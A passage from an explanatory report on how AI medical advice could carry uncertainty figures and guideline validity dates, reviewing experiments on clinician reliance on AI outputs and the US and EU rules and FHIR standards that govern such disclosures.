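Hiding the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy but shifted clinicians' mistakes toward undertreatment. Clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat more patients who needed treatment than clinicians who had no AI. This happened mostly among those who had never used AI in their practice. They had all ticked a box to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the disease, but some may still have taken the missing score as a sign that the AI had found nothing. Jabbour and colleagues note that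 undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

The study used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so about 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own confidence estimates. It would hide more correct scores and show more wrong ones, which would probably reduce the benefit.

### One figure for the answer or several for its parts

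A single percentage can't show which claim in an answer is doubtful, so a developer could give several. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three levels of detail in showing uncertainty on 192 members of the public who didn't work in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions using fixed answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. They could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

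| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A figure for each step in the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Red shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Shading individual words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%, perhaps because a paragraph with only a few red words looks mostly certain. In free text, word probabilities are also a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

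When participants saw uncertainty figures for each step, they became less confident in their own answers, yet they checked less. They followed links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge reliability without leaving the page. That would be fine if the figures were accurate, but the researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident.

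If clinicians behave the same way, the two labels could work against each other. A validity label names a source so that a doctor can open it, but detailed confidence figures might make the doctor feel no need to.

### Words, percentages and "12 in 100"

The simplest uncertainty label is a hedging phrase. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well, possibly because the first phrase clearly expresses doubt about the answer. A reader could take the second to mean that medicine hasn't settled the question, and that the answer might therefore be as good as any other.

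The text around a hedge also affects how certain an answer seems. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that readers take longer answers to be more certain, even when they are no more accurate. A model that adds three sentences of caveats could therefore sound more certain than one that adds none. Developers should probably keep the uncertainty label short and separate from the prose.

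Percentages are more precise than words, but a bare "12%" leaves unclear what it is a percentage of. A *natural frequency* is a count of cases, which makes it harder to confuse patient risk ("12 in 100 patients like her have an embolism") with answer confidence ("95 in 100 answers like this one are correct").

Natural frequencies also make it easier to update a risk after a test. Suppose the D-dimer level is raised in every patient with an embolism and in half of those without one (invented figures). With percentages, a doctor whose patient has a raised level has to combine 12%, 100% and 50%. With counts, of 100 patients, all 12 with an embolism have a raised level, and so do 44 of the 88 without one. The risk is now 12 in 56, or about 21%.

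Most of the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study got this kind of problem badly wrong, so counts might help clinicians a good deal. None of the experiments above tested this by giving clinicians the same probability as a word, a percentage and a count. Counts also help less when software does the updating, and "3 in 1,000" and "2 in 100" are harder to compare than 0.3% and 2%.

Showing performance figures may lower clinicians' trust in AI advice, even when the advice is correct. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed sore throats by video. They rated their trust in a familiar checklist at 4.95 and in an AI display with performance figures at 4.65, although the AI's recommendations were always correct. The difference could equally be due to their familiarity with the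 checklist.

### Citations, and the missing test of dates

None of these experiments tested what clinicians do when shown a validity date. The closest evidence is about citations, which also let a doctor see where advice comes from.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers dermatology questions from retrieved guidelines, textbooks and case reports. 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

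Two rates show how well physicians used the assistant's advice. The first is how often physicians switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the assistant was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians who used the advice perfectly would score 100% on both, while those who always followed it would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

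| The physician's view of the sources | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Overall, the physicians weighed the advice rather than simply following it. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, they gave up a correct answer about two times in three. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomise how convincing the sources were, so some physicians may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the source generously.

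The physicians did not necessarily trust the assistant too much overall. From the counts in the paper, the assistant was right in about 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who always copied its answer would have done better than the physicians' overall 82.6%. These were exam questions, some of which the model may have seen in training, and its lead could disappear with real patients. Even then, clinicians would do better by weighing its advice than by following it only if they could tell good advice from bad.

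A validity label could fail in the same way as a citation. Labeling a misreported recommendation "Guideline, February 2026" would probably make a doctor less likely to question it. A doctor who sees "2018" might also reject advice that still holds.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how often clinicians follow superseded advice and how often they reject old advice that is still valid. Researchers could give clinicians a mix of current and superseded recommendations, some old and some recent, and randomly vary the label: none, a publication date alone, or a date with a statement of whether a newer version exists. A date alone might reduce the use of superseded advice only by making clinicians reject more old advice that is still valid.

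### Labels that clinicians stop noticing

Clinicians may stop noticing a label after a month, even if it works in an experiment. None of these studies lasted long enough to test this. Qazi's and Jabbour's participants saw AI output on six cases, and Lester's pharmacists finished all 200 bottles in about an hour. The bottles also came in a fixed order, so any change over the hour could be due to differences between the bottles.

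*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which tired emergency department doctors used an accurate AI tool less and less as their shifts went on. If doctors don't open the tool, they won't see its labels, though they might still see one that appears automatically.

Better models could make doctors more likely to ignore warnings, because a smaller share of the warnings would point to real errors. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and its label warns about 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. A doctor would see 230 warnings, of which 40 (17%) point to a real error. If a new model makes only 10 errors and the label works as well as before, the doctor would see 206 warnings, of which 8 (4%) point to a real error. To prevent this drop, a developer would need to raise the threshold for a warning as the model improves,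 but the label would then miss more of the remaining errors.

### False reassurance

An overstated confidence figure may do more harm than no figure, because it discourages doctors from checking. Suppose a system labels each of 100 answers 95% certain, but only 80 are right. A doctor who would normally check half of the answers at random would miss about 10 of the 20 errors. The same doctor would miss about 18 if the label led them to check only one answer in ten.

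Clinicians can't be counted on to notice that the figures are wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI system that became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing a decline, though 37.5% said the system had become less reliable when asked directly whether it had changed. Their average trust fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have reacted without being able to say why.

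Seeing patients' outcomes may not correct the error either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed physicians an AI system's classification of each patient and then the outcome after treatment. In one experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both of the AI's groups, and in another it didn't work in either. The physicians trusted the classifications both times, and in the second experiment they didn't realise the treatment was ineffective. The researchers hadn't told them whether the AI had been validated, and suspect the physicians assumed it made no errors. An accurate label might have prevented that assumption, but a miscalibrated one would have strengthened it.

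The most promising remedy so far is the one in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. A record of how the system did on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident and wrong, since it gave people a reason to doubt a high figure. Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. For a question about recently changed guidance, such a label might read:

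> Confidence in this answer: 80%. On 20 earlier questions about guidance that changed in the past year, this system was right 8 times.

The second sentence is a calibration check on a small group, shown to the doctor as a natural frequency. Because the group is small, 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so the doctor learns that the 80% is too high but not by how much. A broader group would give a more precise estimate, but the earlier cases in it would resemble the current one less.

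## Laws and technical standards on what must be stated

As of 5 December 2026, the main US and EU rules on medical software don't require a validity date or calibrated confidence figure beside each answer. Most of what developers must disclose is about the product as a whole.

| Rule | What the developer states | For whom | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support software | The basis for the software's recommendations | Health professionals | Mostly in the product's labelling |
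| US certification rule for health records (HTI-1), until 28 December 2026 | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Selected users in the hospital | Inside the records software |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Intended purpose and limits of accuracy | Users of the device | Instructions for use |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, limitations and means of human oversight | The hospital or clinic | Instructions for use |

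The few legal duties that apply to individual messages are much cruder than validity dates and uncertainty labels. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to put a notice on clinical messages that generative AI wrote for patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The notice is the same whether the message is right or wrong, so it has the same weakness as a stock disclaimer.

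### Options, risk scores and directives

A US law of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or test signals, and it must work with medical information. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the other two: the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently instead of relying primarily on the software. A chatbot that advises patients can't qualify because its recommendations don't go to a health professional.

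In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition narrowly. Software that offered a professional several options could meet it, but software that gave a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" was a device. The FDA counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output. For the breathless patient, both "start an anticoagulant" and "12% probability of pulmonary embolism" would have made the software a device, whereas a list of possible tests might not have. The FDA also counted software for time-critical decisions as a device, which could include software giving any advice on a suspected embolism in an emergency department.

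The FDA's 2022 guidance puts a probability in the same category as a directive, although only the directive contains a judgement about whether treatment is worth its risks. The grouping makes more sense as a way to decide which software to examine before sale. A doctor can compare a list of tests with a guideline, but checking a 12% risk estimate requires outcome data from many patients. Still, the guidance gave developers a reason to leave out the estimate, since a product that only listed tests had a better chance of avoiding regulation.

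Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports criticism that the requirement to list several options made developers invent choices even where guidelines clearly favoured one course. The experiment on sepsis treatment by Sivaraman and colleagues also gave no sign that a list of options leads to better decisions than a single recommendation.

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the new version keeps the four conditions, but the FDA will exercise "enforcement discretion" over software that gives one clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions. The FDA still regards such software as a device but doesn't intend to apply the device requirements to it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agency can withdraw this discretion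 for a product or a whole category if it later decides controls are necessary.

Developers also have to guess when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", because the FDA doesn't define the phrase, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. At a 12% risk of embolism, US guidance clearly favours a D-dimer test, so "measure D-dimer first" probably qualifies if the decision isn't time-critical. A weak recommendation is less likely to qualify, since the choice depends more on the patient. The FDA could reasonably define the phrase in terms of strong recommendations.

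The change's effect on a probability shown on its own is less clear. The new discretion covers a single output where only one option is clinically appropriate, and a probability such as 12% is not a clinical option. If the FDA applies that wording literally, a developer could print "measure D-dimer first" without device review but might need review to add the probability behind it. That would discourage developers from giving the more informative answer.

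The guidance also affects how software may phrase its advice. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers, the FDA allows exempt software to inform or influence a professional's decision but not to direct it. A single recommendation can easily both influence and direct a decision. Participants in Adam and colleagues' study were free to ignore the AI's instructions, but biased instructions still changed whom they sent.

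The line between device and non-device software hasn't moved much for image analysis. DLA Piper explains that software can now draft a report from a radiologist's written findings without being regulated as a device, but software that analyses the scan itself is still a device. The chest X-ray models described earlier would still be devices, regardless of how their outputs showed confidence.

The fourth condition is the closest the FDA comes to asking for the two labels. In 2022 it recommended that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. It also recommended that the output identify gaps such as missing or corrupted patient data. These notices change with the patient, as an uncertainty label should, but the doctor can't tell from them how much a gap affects the answer.

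### The 31 attributes and their removal

Another US rule did require information about accuracy and updating. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health records, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC (2025) reports that 96% of hospitals had a certified system in 2021.

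Under the HTI-1 rule, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to provide 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main subjects, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, and its known risks. Four kinds of attribute bear directly on the two labels:

- whether the output is a prediction, a recommendation or something else
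- whether the tool is meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management
- how well the output matched reality in the developer's test data, in outside data and in the hospital's own data
- how often the developer monitors and updates the tool

The first two come close to the distinction between a probability and a directive. The third, which HTI-1 calls "validity", refers to statistical accuracy, not whether the advice is still current. HTI-1 doesn't prescribe a measure, so a developer can report a good AUROC without disclosing poor calibration.

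HTI-1 also required a simple validity label for software that follows fixed rules from a guideline. The developer had to cite the source and give its release and revision dates. But a language model that restates the same guideline counted as a predictive tool, because it learned from training data, and the 31 attributes didn't include the dates of the guidelines it draws on. The dating requirement therefore didn't cover the tools most likely to mix old and new advice.

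When ONC finalised HTI-1, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the attributes. The rule didn't require developers to show the attributes beside each output, so doctors weren't certain to see them.

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the AI "model card" requirements from its certification programme. ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, listed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision, including the one that contained the model card requirements. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. The final rule still drops the model card requirements.

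*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deleted paragraphs, which cover the source attributes, users' access to them and the developer's duty to manage risks. One of these paragraphs also contained the requirement to give dates for guideline-based tools, so that requirement presumably disappears too. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) says the rule takes effect 60 days after publication on 28 October, and Nonalgorithmic gives the effective date as 28 December. HTI-1 applies until then.

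#### Who reads a model card

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's main reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When ONC adopted the requirement, it had cited two executive orders on AI, which the new administration revoked in January 2025.

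The first reason is plausible, since a doctor has little time during a consultation to look up how a developer validated a tool. But most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and monitor their safety. Those staff need details such as whether anyone has tested a model on patients like theirs. Low use at the bedside is a weak argument for withholding these details from the people who choose the software, though it is a good argument for a shorter label at the bedside.

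Relying on the FDA also leaves a gap, because much of the decision support in health records falls outside its device review, and its new discretion over single recommendations will probably enlarge that group. Nonalgorithmic notes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal requirement left for these tools. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision tools, but it doesn't require a validity date or a confidence figure.

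Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for them again at every model update. For the kidney injury model described earlier, a contract could require the supplier to say which admissions it used for calibration and when it last compared predictions with outcomes. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

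### Instructions for use in the European Union

European law treats probabilities and directives much more alike. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Both "12%" and "start an anticoagulant" count as such information. A general chatbot usually falls outside the regulation if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even if doctors use it that way.

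The regulation requires manufacturers to state the limits of accuracy of a diagnostic device. It also requires a date, but only for the instructions for use, so instructions revised in November 2026 could accompany software that still recommends treatment based on a 2019 guideline.

The AI Act adds more detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an independent assessment. Three of its articles matter most here:

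| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 13 | The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and any known circumstances that affect its performance. They must also help the hospital interpret the output. |
| 14 | The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output. |
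| 15 | The system must be appropriately accurate, and the instructions must declare its accuracy and the measures behind that claim. |

None of these requires a percentage with each answer. The Act also does not specify an accuracy measure, so a manual for the ovarian cancer model ADNEX could report its good AUROC without mentioning that it predicted too few cancers.

Article 14 is unusual because it names the tendency to rely too much on a system, but it doesn't specify how developers should prevent this. Some uncertainty displays have increased agreement with the AI, so a developer would need to test a label on clinicians before presenting it as a safeguard.

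An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care, so they could start on different dates for two AI tools in the same hospital department. The timetable could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

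The Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose something close to a training cutoff. They have to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it includes the latest date on which they collected any. A doctor could look up this date, but it has the same limits as any other training cutoff.

### A label for the model

In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed a one-page "Model Facts" label based on the information sheets that come with medicines. Their example is for a model that estimates the probability of sepsis in the next four hours. The label gives the model's purpose, training data and performance, and warns about misuse. It also states that the model is not meant to guide or drive clinical care, so its output is evidence for a clinician to consider rather than a directive.

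The label gives the model's approval date, the date of its last update and its version number. In the example, the model was approved in 2019 but trained on patients from 2014 and 2015, so a reader who saw only the approval date would think the data were about four years newer than they were. The performance figures include an AUROC but no calibration curve.

A page like this suits a hospital committee. It can't include a particular patient's risk or the date of a particular recommendation, so those have to appear with the answer.

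### The embolism answer as structured data

Hospitals increasingly exchange such information through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a set of record formats from the standards organisation HL7. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes FHIR as the foundation for future certification requirements, so although the rule drops the model cards, it should spread the use of a format that could carry labels. However, most of the relevant FHIR fields are optional.

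FHIR has a record type for clinical recommendations. If the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology published their D-dimer advice in this form, the record might look like this:

| Field | What it means | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| status | Whether the record is a draft, active or retired | Active |
| jurisdiction | Where the advice applies | United States |
| date | When the publisher last changed the record | 19 February 2026 |
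| approvalDate | When the publisher approved the content | Blank unless the publisher supplies it |
| lastReviewDate | When the publisher last reviewed the content | Blank until the first review |
| effectivePeriod | When the advice is meant to be in use | From 19 February 2026, with no end date |

The labelled answer to the doctor contained two more dates that have no field of their own here: April 2025, the limit of the evidence, and 1 December 2026, when the system last looked for a newer version. Putting the second date in lastReviewDate would wrongly suggest that the guideline's publisher had reviewed the advice that day.

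The fields can also mislead when a hospital writes the record itself. If the hospital turned the February guideline into software rules and approved them in June, approvalDate would be June 2026, and a label that printed "approved June 2026" would make the guideline look four months newer. The record also would not update automatically when something outside the guideline changed. For example, a record of the EAU's 2024 advice on sacituzumab could have stayed "active" after the drug lost its US approval.

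#### Recording the probability

FHIR has a separate record for patient risk, called RiskAssessment. The table shows how it could record the risks for the breathless woman and the 57-year-old man with raised blood pressure. The assessment dates are invented.

| Field | Suspected embolism | Cardiovascular risk |
|---|---|---|
| occurrence (date of the assessment) | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
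| method | The risk model and its version | PREVENT calculator |
| basis | Symptoms, contraceptive use, blood pressure and oxygen level | Blood pressure from 24 November 2026 and other measurements |
| outcome | Pulmonary embolism | Cardiovascular disease |
| probability | 12 | 8.4 |
| when (period the probability covers) | 1 December 2026 | December 2026 to December 2036 |
| mitigation | Blank | Medication, diet and exercise |

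The "when" field prevents a reader from mistaking a ten-year risk for a current one. Steps that could reduce the risk go in a separate "mitigation" field, which keeps them apart from the probability. The D-dimer test doesn't belong there, because it can change the estimate but doesn't prevent an embolism. The software would have to put the request for the test in another record.

The probability can also be a range, such as 8% to 17%. FHIR treats the range as the bounds of certainty but has no standard field for the kind of uncertainty it covers. That matters because a range that covers only uncertainty from random sampling can be far too narrow, as it would have been for the ovarian tumour models described earlier.

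FHIR has standard extensions for the quality of evidence and the strength of a recommendation. It therefore covers three of the five possible meanings of a number beside an answer: patient risk, certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation. It has no standard place for the other two, answer confidence and repeatability. If a developer put the 95% confidence in the answer into the "probability" field of RiskAssessment, the next hospital could conclude that the woman almost certainly had a clot.

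RiskAssessment also has no dedicated fields for the patients on whom the developer calibrated the model, the date of the last check against outcomes, or the action threshold. A developer can add extensions for these, but other software can usually ignore an extension that it doesn't recognise. Another hospital might then receive the 12% without the warning that the model's calibration was two years old.

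#### What reaches the screen

A doctor may not see the labels even when the records are complete. CDS Hooks, another HL7 standard, lets outside software show advice inside a health record while the doctor is working. The advice appears on a "card" with a short summary, the name of the source and one of three levels of urgency: info, warning or critical. The card has no standard field for a probability or for the date of the source, so a developer has to write both into the text.

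The health record can use the urgency level to choose a colour. A 12% risk of embolism could appear in red because missing a clot is dangerous, and a doctor could think the red means a clot is likely.

HL7 has also worked on a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, to marking data that an AI system produced or changed. Software can tag the data, name the model and link to a description of it. If a hospital later found that one version of a model had been citing a superseded guideline, staff could search for the records that version had produced or changed. The tag doesn't show whether an answer is likely to be right, so a developer would still have to supply the answer confidence, and two hospitals would have to agree on where to store it.
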